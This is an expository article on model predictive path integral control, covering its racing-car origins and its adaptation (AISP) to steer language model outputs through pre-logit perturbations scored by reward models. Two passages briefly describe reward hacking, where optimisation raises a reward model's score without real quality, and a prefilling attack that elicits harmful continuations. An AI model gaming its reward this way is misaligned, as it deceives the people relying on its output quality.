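# Model predictive path integral control for steering language model outputs at inference time

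## Language models, reward models and the alignment objective

Model predictive path integral control (MPPI) is a robotics method for choosing actions. A computer simulates many randomly perturbed plans, scores each one, and averages the perturbations, giving more weight to those that scored well. *Test-time reward-guided alignment of language models* (Kanai, Yoshida and colleagues, October 2025) applied MPPI to language models in a method called AISP (adaptive importance sampling on pre-logits). AISP adds random vectors to a model's internal state before each word and learns which additions lead to better responses.

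AISP is a form of test-time alignment, or inference-time alignment, which adjusts a model's outputs to suit a goal while the model is in use, without changing its weights, the numbers it learned in training. The usual motive is to avoid retraining, which takes a great deal of computation for a large model. Test-time alignment is also useful when the goal differs from user to user or shifts over time, or when a developer has access only to an evaluator's scores and not to its workings, as Entesari, Zhang and colleagues (2026) point out in *Minimally Invasive Steering of Language Models*.

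### From prefix to token

A language model works on tokens, which are words or pieces of words. It takes in the text so far (the prefix), and a deep stack of neural-network layers turns that text into a vector z. Kanai and colleagues call z the pre-logit, because one more step produces the logits. In that step a linear layer, with a weight matrix W and a bias vector b, maps z to one score, or logit, for every token in the vocabulary. The softmax function then exponentiates each logit and divides by the sum, which gives the probabilities:

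P(next token | prefix) = softmax(Wz + b)

The software picks a token, appends it to the prefix and runs the model again. Jurafsky and Martin (2026) illustrate this loop in *Speech and Language Processing* with the prefix "So long and thanks for" and a four-word vocabulary. Logits of 1.2, 0.9, 0.1 and −0.5 for "all", "the", "your" and "that" become probabilities of 0.44, 0.33, 0.15 and 0.08. If the software picks "all", the probability of "the" in the next distribution is 0.77. Always picking the most likely token (greedy decoding) tends to give generic, repetitive text, so most systems sample from the distribution instead. They often divide the logits by a decoding temperature first, to make the draw more or less random. This temperature is separate from the temperature λ used below.

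Since W and b stay fixed, adding a vector u to z is enough to change which token the model outputs. In control theory, u is called a control input. Suppose the vocabulary has three tokens, A, B and C, the pre-logit z is (2, 1), the rows of W are (1, 0), (0, 1) and (0, 0), and b is zero. The logits are then 2, 1 and 0, and the probabilities are 0.665, 0.245 and 0.090. Adding u = (0, 1.5) to z raises the second logit by 1.5 and changes the probabilities to 0.359, 0.592 and 0.049, which makes B more likely than A.

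In a real model, u has far fewer entries than the vocabulary has tokens, so it cannot set each token's logit separately. The choice of u also affects later tokens. If it leads the model to output B instead of A, B enters the prefix and changes every later pre-logit. Even a small u at the fifth token may therefore lead to a very different response, and it is hard to tell whether that u was a good choice before the response is finished.

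### Reward models

Something has to score the finished response. In most of this work that is a reward model, a trained model that takes a prompt and a response and returns a number meant to predict human preference. Lambert (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, describes the standard construction. Annotators see two responses to the same prompt and mark the one they prefer. Developers take a language model, attach a small linear layer that outputs a single number from the last hidden state, and train it on the assumption that

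P(annotator prefers y₁ to y₂) = 1 / (1 + exp(−(r₁ − r₂)))

where r₁ and r₂ are the two scores. This is the Bradley–Terry model of paired comparisons. Fitting it amounts to logistic regression on differences in reward, as *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) puts it. A gap of 1 between the scores predicts that annotators will choose the higher-scoring response 73% of the time, and a gap of 2 predicts 88%. Scores of 103 and 102 make the same prediction as scores of 3 and 2, so the zero point is arbitrary.

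A reward model's score is an imperfect measure of quality. Annotators mark which of two responses is better, but as Lambert notes, both may be wrong. Annotators also disagree with one another, and the model reduces their various criteria to a single number. For these reasons, *From Approximation to Emergence* recommends judging a reward model by its accuracy on held-out comparisons, its calibration and its downstream results, rather than treating the raw score as an absolute measure of value. A method that optimises the score strongly can find responses that the reward model rates highly but people do not. In this failure, called over-optimisation or reward hacking, the score keeps rising after real quality has stopped improving.

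### The objective and its solution

One defence is to charge the method for every departure from the original model's behaviour. The usual measure of departure is the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence. If p(y | x) is the probability that the base model gives response y to prompt x, and q(y | x) is the probability after some intervention, then

KL(q ‖ p) = Σ q(y | x) log [ q(y | x) / p(y | x) ]

with the sum running over all responses. With natural logarithms the unit is the nat. The divergence is zero only when the two distributions are identical. In the three-token example the control input moved the distribution by 0.272 nats. Exchanging the roles of q and p gives 0.249, so the order matters. For a response of many tokens, the total is the sum of the divergences expected at each token along the way.

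The standard objective is to choose q so as to maximise

expected reward − λ × KL(q ‖ p)

where λ, the temperature, is in effect a price: a further nat of departure is worth it only if it buys at least λ units of reward. Beirami, Agarwal and colleagues (2024), in *Theoretical Guarantees on the Best-of-n Alignment Policy*, treat this as the problem at the core of a whole range of alignment methods. They give a second reason for the penalty, which is that a model that stays close to its starting point largely keeps the abilities it had.

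If q may be any distribution at all, the problem has an exact solution, the reward-tilted distribution:

q⋆(y | x) = p(y | x) exp(r(x, y)/λ) / η(x)

The normalising constant η(x) is the sum of p(y | x) exp(r(x, y)/λ) over all responses, and it makes the probabilities add up to one. *Exponential families from a single KL identity* (2026) traces the formula to the Boltzmann distribution of statistical physics and, within control theory, to work by Emanuel Todorov in 2007 and to the path-integral methods that Hilbert Kappen published in 2005. Because control theory uses the same formula, a technique for driving vehicles can be applied to text. The next section derives the formula for control inputs.

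The three-token example illustrates the tilt if each token is a complete response, B has a reward of 1.5, the others have a reward of zero, and λ = 1. Tilting multiplies B's probability by exp(1.5), or 4.48, before renormalising, which has the same effect as adding 1.5 to its logit. The solution is therefore the distribution that the control input produced, 0.359, 0.592 and 0.049. It scores 0.616 under the objective, compared with 0.367 for the unchanged base model. A model that always outputs B scores 0.092 because the KL penalty cancels nearly all of the reward. With λ = 0.5 the penalty is weaker, and the best distribution gives B a probability of 0.867.

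Adding a constant to every reward has no effect here because the constant cancels against η, but doubling every reward is equivalent to halving λ. A value of λ tuned for one reward model is therefore a poor guide to the right value for another.

In the tiny example, a control input happened to reach the optimum exactly. Entesari and colleagues note that, in general, adding one vector to the pre-logits at each position cannot reproduce the reward-tilted distribution, so steering can only approximate it.

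The constant η cannot be computed exactly, because the sum needs a probability and a reward for every possible response, and a vocabulary of 50,000 tokens allows about 10⁴⁷⁰ responses of 100 tokens. *On KL-Regularized Policy Optimization* (2026) shows that the average of exp(r/λ) over responses sampled from the base model is an unbiased estimate of η. But when λ is small, this average depends on rare high rewards. Suppose that one response in 10,000 has a reward of 5, all others have a reward of zero, and λ = 0.5. The true value of η is about 3.2. A batch of 100 samples will miss the rare response about 99% of the time and give an estimate of 1. When the batch does include it, the estimate will usually be about 221.

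Generating token by token from q⋆ faces the same difficulty. Rohatgi, Shetty and colleagues (2025), in *Taming Imperfect Process Verifiers*, show that it would be easy with a function that returns the expected value of exp(r/λ) for any unfinished response, but computing that function exactly is typically intractable too. Developers can train an approximation, which is one kind of value function (a function that predicts the final reward from an unfinished response), but small errors accumulate. In one example the paper constructs, when the value function has a relative error of ε, the distance between the output distribution and q⋆ grows at least in proportion to ε times the square root of the response's length, up to a fixed limit.

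### Changing the weights or the generation

Developers can pursue the objective by changing the model's weights, as in reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) and direct preference optimisation (DPO), so that its distribution moves towards q⋆. They can instead intervene each time the model generates, which avoids training the language model but adds computation to every prompt. *Gradient-Guided Reward Optimization for Inference-time Alignment* (Lin and Zhang, 2026) sorts these interventions by the size of the unit they act on. Some methods use a reward to adjust the choice of each token, so they need a score for incomplete text. Others generate a stretch of text at a time and refine or replace it, and others choose among whole responses generated as usual. Steering the pre-logit acts on a hidden state before the model chooses the next token.

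Best-of-N, the simplest method for whole responses, generates N responses from the base model, scores each with the reward model and keeps the one with the highest score. It is also a strong baseline that every other method has to beat. Beirami and colleagues cite several studies in which it had a higher win rate than reinforcement learning at the same KL divergence.

They also proved that the KL divergence of best-of-N from the base model is at most log N − (N−1)/N, and that its win rate is at most N/(N+1). The win rate is how often the best-of-N response outscores a single fresh response from the base model, with ties counting half. To see where the win rate bound comes from, suppose we draw N + 1 responses from the base model, set one aside as the base model's entry and give the other N to best-of-N. If there are no ties, the one set aside is the best of all with probability 1/(N+1), so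 best-of-N wins with probability N/(N+1).

| N | KL divergence, at most (nats) | Win rate, at most |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 0.500 |
| 4 | 0.636 | 0.800 |
| 16 | 1.835 | 0.941 |
| 64 | 3.175 | 0.985 |
| 256 | 4.549 | 0.996 |

The same reward model selected the responses and judged them in the last column, so 0.985 does not predict how often people would prefer them. Earlier papers treated the formula for the KL column as exact, but Beirami and colleagues disproved this with a model that has two equally likely outputs, one good and one bad. For that model, the divergence never exceeds log 2 (0.693 nats), however large N becomes, and the win rate approaches 0.75. The formula is close to exact when every individual response is improbable, as with long open-ended answers. It overstates the divergence for prompts like "What is the capital of France?", where the same few answers recur.

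Best-of-N can only select from responses the base model already produces. If one response in 1,000 is acceptable, 64 draws contain an acceptable one about 6% of the time. Lin and Zhang encountered this limit with an attack that supplies the opening words of a harmful answer for the model to continue. The attack succeeded 54.0% of the time against Meta's Llama 3.1 8B Instruct, and best-of-64 reduced that only to 34.3%. Drawing more samples helps, but it also gives the reward model more chances to score a bad response highly, so larger pools tend to make reward hacking worse.

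### Importance sampling

Importance sampling weights all N responses instead of keeping only the best one, as best-of-N does. Chatterjee and Diaconis (2015), in *The sample size required in importance sampling*, describe it as estimating an average under one distribution, the target, using samples from another, the proposal. Each sample's weight is its probability under the target divided by its probability under the proposal. If the target's normalising constant can't be computed, dividing by the sum of the weights cancels it. With the reward-tilted distribution as target and the base model as proposal, the weight of a response before this division is exp(r/λ), so η isn't needed.

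In the three-token example, with a reward of 1.5 for B and λ = 1, ten draws from the base model might give A seven times, B twice and C once. Each A and each C has weight 1, and each B has weight 4.48, so B's share of the total weight is 8.96/16.96, or 0.53. This is fairly close to B's true probability under the tilted distribution, 0.592, but the estimate varies with the draws. Three Bs and seven other tokens would have given 0.66, and about one batch in 16 contains no B and gives an estimate of zero.

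The spread of the weights gives some warning of a poor estimate. *Importance Sampling and Necessary Sample Size* (2016) converts this spread into an effective sample size, which is the number of samples divided by the exponential of the KL divergence between the normalised weights and equal weights. The ten draws above have an effective size of about 7.7. If a single sample carries nearly all the weight, as happens when λ is very small, the effective size is close to 1 however many samples there are. The check can't detect a batch that missed every B, because the weights in that batch are equal and its effective size is the full number of samples.

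Chatterjee and Diaconis proved that, under conditions that often hold in large systems, the number of samples needed is about exp(KL), where KL is the divergence of the target distribution from the proposal. Fewer samples will probably not be enough. The toy example needs only one or two. But divergences add up along a response, so 100 tokens that each diverged by 0.272 nats would total 27.2 nats and require about 650 billion samples.

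Generating that many responses for each prompt is impractical, so the proposal has to move closer to the target. Each sample's weight then becomes exp(r/λ) times the response's probability under the base model, divided by its probability under the new proposal. A good new proposal is hard to write down for whole responses but much easier for control inputs, which are vectors of real numbers, so a Gaussian works. MPPI and AISP both use a Gaussian proposal and use the weighted samples from each batch to set the Gaussian's mean for the next.

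## How MPPI works, as first used to drive a small racing car

In MPPI, the Gaussian covers a machine's planned sequence of commands, with some random spread around each command. Williams, Drews and colleagues (2017) derived the method in *Information Theoretic Model Predictive Control* and tested it on a one-fifth-scale electric car, which drove itself around a dirt track at the Georgia Institute of Technology. The car weighs about 22 kg, can reach 113 km/h and carries all its computers on board. The team wanted it to drive at the limit of its grip. Many autonomous vehicles first plan a path and then use a second program to follow it. That works at ordinary speeds, but near the limit of grip the car may be physically unable to follow the planned path. MPPI plans the commands directly, so the simulated car can carry out every plan that MPPI considers.

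### The control problem

Seven numbers describe the state x of the car: two for its position and one each for heading, roll, forward speed, sideways speed and rate of turn. The control input v has two entries, steering and throttle. A model f, which the team fitted to 30 minutes of human driving, predicts the next state:

xₜ₊₁ = f(xₜ, vₜ)

The controller does not set v exactly. It chooses a command uₜ, and the actual input is a random draw centred on that command:

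vₜ ~ N(uₜ, Σ)

Here N is a Gaussian distribution and the covariance matrix Σ sets the size of the noise. The noise is realistic for the car because its servomotors carry out each command with some error. The method also uses the noise to generate the variations it tries.

The horizon, or the stretch of future that each plan covers, was two seconds. At 40 steps a second that makes 80 steps. Write U for the 80 commands and V for the 80 noisy inputs. Running the model forward through V produces a trajectory, which has the cost

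S(V) = c(x₀) + c(x₁) + … + c(x₇₉) + φ(x₈₀)

where c is the cost of being in a given state and φ is an extra cost for the final one. Low costs are good, so −S takes the place of the reward in the previous section. For the car, c had three parts. One grew with distance from the middle of the track and added a penalty of 10,000 beyond the edge. Another was the squared difference between the car's speed and a target speed. The last discouraged sliding, with another penalty of 10,000 once the car pointed more than about 43 degrees away from its direction of travel.

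### From free energy to a weighted average

With −S as the reward, the objective is to find a distribution Q over inputs that minimises

E_Q[S(V)] + λ KL(Q ‖ P)

where E_Q is the average under Q. The base distribution P is a Gaussian around some nominal plan, such as leaving the steering and throttle at zero. If Q is a Gaussian with the same covariance, the divergence is half the squared distance between the two plans, measured relative to the size of the noise. The KL term therefore acts as the penalty on large commands that control engineers commonly use, and it makes control expensive wherever the noise is small.

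Williams and colleagues find the optimum by way of the free energy, a quantity from statistical physics:

F = log E_P[exp(−S(V)/λ)]

Importance sampling turns the average under P into an average under Q:

F = log E_Q[exp(−S(V)/λ) p(V)/q(V)]

By Jensen's inequality, the logarithm of an average is at least as large as the average of the logarithms. Moving the logarithm inside the average gives

F ≥ E_Q[−S(V)/λ + log(p(V)/q(V))]

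The right-hand side is the objective divided by −λ. Multiplying both sides by −λ reverses the inequality:

−λF ≤ E_Q[S(V)] + λ KL(Q ‖ P)

No distribution can bring the objective below −λF. The two sides are equal when the quantity inside the logarithm is the same for every V, which happens when

q⋆(V) = exp(−S(V)/λ) p(V) / η

This is the reward-tilted distribution again, with a cost in place of a reward. As a check, suppose λ = 1 and there are only two plans, with costs of 0 and 2, that are equally likely under P. The bound −λF is then 0.566. Leaving P unchanged gives an objective of 1, and always choosing the lower-cost plan gives 0.693, all of which is KL penalty. The optimal distribution gives the lower-cost plan a probability of 0.881 and reaches the bound exactly.

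A controller can't draw samples from Q⋆ directly, and it has to send the motors one definite command. What it can do is move the mean U of its own Gaussian, Q_U. Williams and colleagues choose the mean that minimises KL(Q⋆ ‖ Q_U). The only part of this divergence that depends on U is the average squared distance between the inputs v and the commands u when v comes from Q⋆. The point with the smallest average squared distance to a set of points is their mean, so

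uₜ⋆ = E_Q⋆[vₜ]

The original objective equals λ KL(Q ‖ Q⋆) plus a constant. Minimising it over Gaussians is a non-convex problem that calls for gradient steps, and Williams and colleagues considered the step sizes too hard to tune in real time. MPPI instead minimises KL(Q⋆ ‖ Q), which reduces the solution to an average, but the resulting plan need not have the lowest expected cost.

Importance sampling estimates the average. The controller draws inputs from a Gaussian around its current plan Û and gives each sequence a weight proportional to

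exp(−S(V)/λ) × p(V)/q(V | Û)

The second factor corrects for sampling around Û instead of from P. If P is centred on zero, lowering λ also lowers the control cost, which is awkward for an engineer who wants to change only one of them. The team therefore centred P on α times the current plan, where α is between 0 and 1, and this gave the control cost its own coefficient, γ = λ(1 − α). On the car λ was 12.5 and γ was 0.1, which makes α 0.992. With those settings the KL term penalised changes to the previous plan but barely penalised large commands themselves. The correction may not be essential in practice. *MPPI-Generic*, a software library for the method, lets users switch it off because Vlahov, Gibson and colleagues (2024) had seen better trajectories without it on the same kind of car.

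### The control loop

The controller repeats the following steps 40 times a second:

1. Estimate the car's current state from its sensors.
2. Draw many sequences of random perturbations, add each to the current plan and simulate the result. Each simulated trajectory is a rollout.
3. Compute the cost of every rollout, subtract the lowest cost from all of them, and turn the differences into weights that add up to one.
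4. Add the weighted average of the perturbations to the plan and smooth it.
5. Send the first command to the motors, move the other 79 forward by one step, fill the empty last place with a default command, and start again.

For example, three rollouts might perturb the first steering command by +0.3, −0.1 and −0.4, with costs of 100, 110 and 160. If we omit the correction factor for simplicity, λ = 12.5 gives weights of 0.686, 0.308 and 0.006, and the steering command changes by +0.173. A much smaller λ would put nearly all the weight on the first rollout and change the command by +0.3. A very large λ would weight all three equally and change it by −0.07. Subtracting the lowest cost doesn't affect the weights and only prevents the computer from rounding every exponential to zero.

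Planning two seconds ahead, carrying out the first fortieth of a second of the plan and then planning again is called receding-horizon control, or model predictive control. It lets the car respond to a bump or a skid that the model did not predict. No plan has to be perfect, because the next round starts from the unused part of the last plan and improves it. *Model Predictive Path Integral Control using Covariance Variable Importance Sampling* (2015), an earlier paper on MPPI, says this scheme requires rapid convergence to a good command and enough computing power to simulate many trajectories in real time.

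A graphics processor (GPU) meets the second requirement because rollouts are independent and can run in parallel. Williams and colleagues calculate that 1,200 rollouts of 2.5 seconds each, at 40 rounds a second, need 4.8 million evaluations of the car model every second. Their program could handle a few thousand rollouts per round, but they do not state how many they used on the track.

After a hard knock to the car, every rollout sampled around the previous plan may end badly. The controller therefore centres slightly under 1% of its rollouts on zero commands, so it can start afresh.

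### Costs that jump

Other methods of model predictive control improve a plan by following the gradient of its cost. They are efficient, but Vlahov and colleagues note that they generally need a cost and a model that are continuously differentiable. A penalty that jumps from 0 to 10,000 at the edge of the track has a gradient of zero on both sides of the edge and none at the edge, so the gradient can't show which way to steer. MPPI uses only the total cost of each rollout. A rollout that costs 10,000 more than the best one has its weight multiplied by exp(−800), which a computer rounds to zero, so it drops out of the average. Limits on steering and throttle are just as easy to include, because the simulation clips any input that exceeds them.

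With a constant penalty for leaving the track, the controller worked in a perfect simulation but failed on the real car. A strong disturbance could send most rollouts off the track, leaving too few to average. The team solved this by multiplying the penalty by 0.9 for each step into the future, so that it fell from 10,000 to about 2 by the end of the horizon. Rollouts that left the track only near the end could then still contribute to the average.

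### On the track

Williams and colleagues compared MPPI with the most similar method, the cross-entropy method. It also samples and simulates plans, but it gives equal weight to a fixed share of the best ones and ignores the rest. In the three-rollout example, averaging the best two would change the steering by +0.10. On the car, the cross-entropy method kept the best 20%. If fewer than 20% of the rollouts stay on the track, it has to include some that leave it, whereas MPPI can give those almost no weight.

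Both methods used the same cost function, noise and control loop. The cross-entropy method, which served as the baseline, normally narrows its noise as it settles on a good plan. The team modified it to keep the noise constant, because a narrow search is risky when conditions change at every step.

The experiment had 24 conditions: two methods, two car models, three target speeds and two directions of travel. The aim was 100 laps in each. The car completed them in 17 conditions, for a total of over 1,700 laps and 100 km. In the other seven it drove too recklessly or unstably to finish. The success rates leave out laps that failed for outside reasons, such as a lost GPS signal. These are the results with the better car model, a small neural network:

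| Target speed and direction | MPPI: laps completed | MPPI: mean lap time | Cross-entropy: laps completed | Cross-entropy: mean lap time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 6 m/s, counter-clockwise | 100% | 16.98 s | 100% | 12.61 s |
| 6 m/s, clockwise | 100% | 16.03 s | 100% | 12.58 s |
| 8.5 m/s, counter-clockwise | 100% | 11.78 s | 91.2% | 10.74 s |
| 8.5 m/s, clockwise | 100% | 12.16 s | 85.4% | 10.83 s |
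| 11 m/s, counter-clockwise | 100% | 9.27 s | 66.3% | 8.42 s |
| 11 m/s, clockwise | 76% | 10.09 s | under 50% | – |

At every target speed, the cross-entropy method drove faster but less carefully than MPPI. Because the target speed is only one term in the cost function, a fairer comparison is between the fastest laps each method could drive without failing. These laps averaged 12.58 seconds for the cross-entropy method and 9.27 seconds for MPPI, which reached a top speed of 9.06 m/s.

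With the neural network, MPPI failed only when driving clockwise at the highest target speed. Each time, the model predicted that the car would turn more sharply than it did, so the car ran wide and hit the barrier. Better sampling can't correct this kind of prediction error. The team thought it probably arose because the human driver had reacted slightly differently in the two directions while collecting the training data. With the other model, a weighted sum of 25 formulas based on vehicle physics, MPPI completed every lap at 6 m/s, about 89% at 8.5 m/s and fewer than half at 11 m/s. That model explained 68% of the variance in held-out driving data, compared with 78% for the neural network.

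### Origins in path integral control

The idea of controlling a system by averaging over random trajectories is older than MPPI. *Advancing Frontiers of Path Integral Theory for Stochastic Optimal Control* (Patil, 2025) traces it to work that recast quantum mechanics as a control problem, and credits Itami with the first such algorithm in the early 2000s.

Kappen applied the idea to noisy systems in 2005. The standard approach is to solve the Hamilton–Jacobi–Bellman equation for J(x, t), the lowest expected cost from state x at time t. The equation is non-linear, and solving it numerically becomes impractical in more than a few dimensions. In *Path integrals and symmetry breaking for optimal control theory*, Kappen substitutes J = −λ log ψ. The non-linear terms cancel if control enters the dynamics linearly and has a quadratic cost, with less weight in directions where the noise is large.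 Then ψ is an average of exp(−S/λ) over random trajectories without control, which a computer can estimate by simulation. This average is the path integral that gave the method its name, and its logarithm is the free energy.

Todorov independently found a class of decision problems whose equations become linear in a similar way. Evangelos Theodorou and colleagues brought path integrals into robot learning in 2010, and Theodorou later helped develop MPPI.

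The derivation by Williams and colleagues allows any model f, including a neural network, and gives the same command as Kappen's theory where both apply. For systems that Kappen's theory doesn't cover, it doesn't guarantee the lowest expected cost. Patil calls MPPI's use of KL minimisation for these systems a heuristic and considers the limitation unresolved.

### Several good plans

If an obstacle is straight ahead and the car can pass it equally well on either side, rollouts on both sides get high weights, and their average goes into the obstacle. Honda, Akai and colleagues (2023), in *Stein Variational Guided Model Predictive Path Integral Control*, trace the problem to the order of the distributions in KL(Q⋆ ‖ Q_U). That divergence becomes very large if Q_U gives little probability to something likely under Q⋆, so the Gaussian spreads out to cover both routes. With the order reversed,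 it would concentrate on one route.

Averaging can be the right choice. Kappen shows that when an obstacle is far off and the noise is large, it is best to keep to the middle and choose a side later, since the noise may push the system one way in the meantime. Averaging becomes dangerous if the controller is still doing it when it has to choose a side.

One remedy is to keep several plans at once. *Stein Variational Model Predictive Control* (2020) moves a set of plans towards lower cost while a repulsive term keeps them from all ending up in the same place. In a simulated test, a robot arm with seven joints had to reach a target behind obstacles, and the most direct opening was too narrow for it. MPPI and the cross-entropy method got stuck there. The new method, using four plans and the same total number of samples, found the way round.

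Honda and colleagues object that this takes repeated updates, which leave time for fewer samples, and that a robot ultimately needs only one command. They use a similar procedure to move a single guide plan towards a good route, then centre MPPI on it and adjust the noise to fit. In simulation, with a limit of about 20 milliseconds per decision, their method hit 4.0% of obstacles. The method with several plans hit 12.4%, and ordinary MPPI hit between 13.6% and 24.4%, depending on its noise setting. On a real one-tenth-scale car, the rates were 15.4% for the guided version and 55.6% for MPPI. That test had only 18 laps with obstacles, and MPPI's noise setting was not the one that had avoided them best in simulation. Less noise reduced MPPI's collisions but made the car worse at following sharp bends.

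*Stein-based Optimization of Sampling Distributions in Model Predictive Path Integral Control* (Aldrich and Jenkins, 2025) uses the same kind of update between control steps to change the noise distribution, which therefore does not have to stay Gaussian.

### Wasted samples

When most rollouts are bad, the effective sample size is small. *Exploration as Feedback in Model Predictive Path Integral Control* (2026) bases it on one divided by the sum of the squared weights, which is about 1.8 for the three rollouts above. Increasing the noise widens the search, but it also changes the optimum because the same covariance appears in the base distribution.

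Unstable systems are the hardest case. If each step multiplies a deviation by 1.1, 80 steps multiply it by about 2,000, so a small early perturbation ruins the rest of the rollout. *Hybrid Feedback Sampling for Sample-Efficient Model Predictive Control* (2026) proves that for a class of unstable linear systems, the chance of sampling a stable trajectory is exponentially small, even if the proposal is centred on the best plan. The racing car was largely free of this problem because its dynamics, though strongly non-linear, are mostly stable.

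One remedy is to correct each rollout as it unfolds. In *Safety in Augmented Importance Sampling*, Gandhi, Almubarak and colleagues (2022) add a feedback controller that steers every simulated trajectory away from obstacles while the random perturbations continue. They chose the controller by having three candidates follow an unsafe path under heavy noise. The one they adopted kept all 500 simulated runs safe, while about 27% of runs failed with one alternative and about 60% with the other. The designer needs to know enough about the system to build such a controller.

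Other work makes better use of each sample. *Sample-Efficient Model Predictive Control via Proximal Policy Optimization* (2026) borrows a technique from reinforcement learning, reusing earlier rollouts, and tests it on simulated or physical tasks with four-legged robots and quadrotors. *Generalized Model Predictive Path Integral Control as Expectation–Maximization* (2026) shows that repeating the MPPI update is a form of expectation–maximization, a standard statistical algorithm. This gives convergence results and extends the update to non-Gaussian proposals.

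### Jerky noise

MPPI normally draws each step's perturbation independently, so its commands can jump back and forth, which engineers call chattering. Independent noise also explores poorly, because its ups and downs cancel. On the racing car, the steering noise had a standard deviation of about 0.17 per step, but only 0.02 when averaged over 80 steps. A rollout that held the steering 0.1 further to one side for the full two seconds would have been a five-standard-deviation event.

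Williams and colleagues smoothed the plan after each update, which reduces chattering but doesn't change the samples. Vlahov, Gibson and colleagues (2024), in *Low Frequency Sampling in Model Predictive Path Integral Control*, instead draw noise that changes slowly over time, so that more rollouts contain sustained turns. This performed at least as well as independent noise in simulation and on hardware. *LP-MPPI* (2025) passes the noise through a low-pass filter, which gives the designer more direct control over how quickly the perturbations may vary. *Smooth Model Predictive Path Integral Control without Smoothing* (2021) perturbs the command's rate of change and adds up the results, so the command can't jump. In driving tests, this reduced chattering without a separate filter and outperformed ordinary MPPI when the surroundings changed quickly.

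## AISP, which applies MPPI to a language model's last hidden state

In AISP, the language model takes the place of the car, and vectors added to its pre-logits take the place of steering and throttle. Kanai, Yoshida and colleagues (2025) posted the preprint in October 2025 and revised it in February 2026. It is now called *Test-Time Alignment of LLMs via Sampling-Based Optimal Control in pre-logit space*. A version for a workshop at the machine-learning conference NeurIPS 2025 is called *Inference-time alignment of language models by importance sampling on pre-logit space*.

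### From steering commands to pre-logits

Each part of MPPI has a counterpart in AISP:

| | MPPI on the racing car | AISP |
|---|---|---|
| State | Position, heading, speeds and so on | The prefix, from which the model computes the pre-logit |
| Command | Steering and throttle | A vector added to the pre-logit |
| Dynamics | A learned model of the car | The frozen language model, which adds one token to the prefix |
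| Cost | Summed over 80 steps, plus a final cost | Minus the reward model's score for the finished response |
| Horizon | Two seconds | The whole response, up to 128 tokens |
| Rollouts per update | Up to a few thousand | 32 |
| Updates | One for each command carried out | 32 for each prompt |
| Output | The first command of the plan | The best response generated so far |

AISP uses the same mathematics as MPPI, with the reward r in place of −S. The first two of Kanai and colleagues' three theorems restate the free-energy bound and the formula for the best mean from the racing-car work. The base distribution P is a Gaussian centred on zero, which corresponds to leaving the model unchanged.

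AISP's plan is much larger than the car's, which had 160 numbers. Llama 3 8B, one of the models in the experiments, has pre-logits with 4,096 entries, so a plan for 128 tokens has 524,288 numbers. AISP has only 32 scores from which to improve the plan in each round.

Unlike the car's controller, whose learned model was sometimes wrong, AISP has no prediction error, because it generates its rollouts with the same model it is steering. Each rollout is therefore a real response that the software could show to the user.

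### The algorithm

For each prompt, AISP works as follows:

1. Set the mean uₜ to zero for every token position t.
2. For each of 32 rollouts, draw a control input vₜ at every position from a Gaussian with mean uₜ and variance σ² in each entry.
3. Generate the 32 responses in parallel. At each position, run the frozen model on the prefix, add vₜ to the pre-logit, apply the final linear layer and append the token with the highest logit. Stop at the end-of-text token or after 128 tokens.
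4. Score each finished response with the reward model. If one beats the best score so far, store it.
5. Give rollout i a weight proportional to exp(rᵢ/λ − ((1−α)/σ²) Σₜ uₜ·vₜ), and scale the weights so that they add up to one.
6. Replace each uₜ with the weighted average of the 32 vectors vₜ.
7. Return to step 2. After 32 rounds, output the stored response.

The second term in step 5 is MPPI's correction for sampling around the current mean, and it has the same factor α as the car's controller.

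Step 3 uses greedy decoding because Kanai and colleagues observed that sampling tokens made AISP worse. They don't say why, but a plausible reason is that with greedy decoding, the control inputs fully determine the response, so any difference in reward between two rollouts comes from their control inputs. If AISP also sampled tokens, a rollout could score well because of a lucky sample, and AISP would give its control inputs more weight.

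Adaptive importance sampling, the statistical technique in AISP's name, often combines the samples from all rounds in its final estimate, but AISP uses only the current round's samples for each update, to save computation. Its output is always one of the 1,024 responses it has already scored, not a new response generated from the final mean, so the learned mean serves only to improve the samples in later rounds.

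### One update worked through

Suppose the control input is a single number at a single position, and AISP is in its first round, so u = 0 and the correction term is zero. Three rollouts have control inputs of 0.4, −0.2 and 0.6, and their responses score −3, −2 and −1.

| λ | Weights | New mean |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0.000, 0.000, 1.000 | 0.600 |
| 0.5 | 0.016, 0.117, 0.867 | 0.503 |
| 5 | 0.269, 0.329, 0.402 | 0.283 |

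With λ = 0.1, the new mean is essentially the best rollout's control input. With λ = 5, it is close to 0.267, the unweighted average of the three draws.

Suppose the third response scored best because a control input above 0.5 makes the model output a better word. If σ² is 0.5, a draw centred on zero exceeds 0.5 about 24% of the time, while a draw centred on the new mean of 0.503 exceeds it about 50% of the time. The next round will therefore contain about twice as many responses with the better word, and its fresh noise can produce improvements elsewhere.

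In a full response, each uₜ is tied to a position and stays the same whatever text precedes it, so step 6 can average vectors that acted on different text. For example, one rollout may begin "Yes, you can" and another "I would advise against", but step 6 averages their tenth vectors even though each helped choose a word in a different sentence. This does less harm once most rollouts share an opening, because their later vectors then act on similar text. Rollouts that end early cause a similar problem. If a response stops after 40 tokens, its remaining 88 vectors had no effect on its score, but they get the same weight in the average as the first 40.

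MPPI's plans for the car also assigned each command to a time step. But a slightly different steering command puts the car in a slightly different position, so the later commands still roughly fit. In text, a tiny change in a pre-logit either leaves the token unchanged or replaces it with another.

### No replanning

AISP leaves out MPPI's receding horizon, which for text would mean settling the first token and then optimising the rest of the response. Kanai and colleagues instead keep the window fixed from the first token to the last, because responses lose diversity once their opening tokens are settled. If the first round settled on "Yes", the other 31 rounds could not try a response beginning with "No".

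Replanning would also take more computation. With one update of 32 rollouts before each of 128 tokens, the model would generate about twice as many tokens as it does in AISP's 1,024 complete responses.

"Predictive control" is a doubtful description of AISP. *Learning Sampling Distributions for Model Predictive Control* (2022) describes model predictive control as optimising again at each time step, over a finite horizon and with an approximate model, and then applying the first control. AISP instead optimises one complete sequence against an exact model and outputs the complete result. This is trajectory optimisation, for which engineers also use MPPI's update. "Sampling-based optimal control", the phrase in the preprint's current title, describes AISP better. Kanai and colleagues acknowledge the difference and say that changing the sampling procedure would turn AISP into MPPI on pre-logits.

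AISP may lose little by not replanning. The car had to replan because its model was imperfect and the track was bumpy, and neither problem arises when a language model generates text. Replanning would, however, let AISP fit later control inputs to an opening that is already fixed, which would remove the averaging problem described above.

### Best-of-N as a special case

By the third theorem, AISP with a single round becomes best-of-N over its n candidates as λ approaches zero. The best rollout's weight approaches one, so the new mean becomes that rollout's control inputs, and greedy decoding with them reproduces its response.

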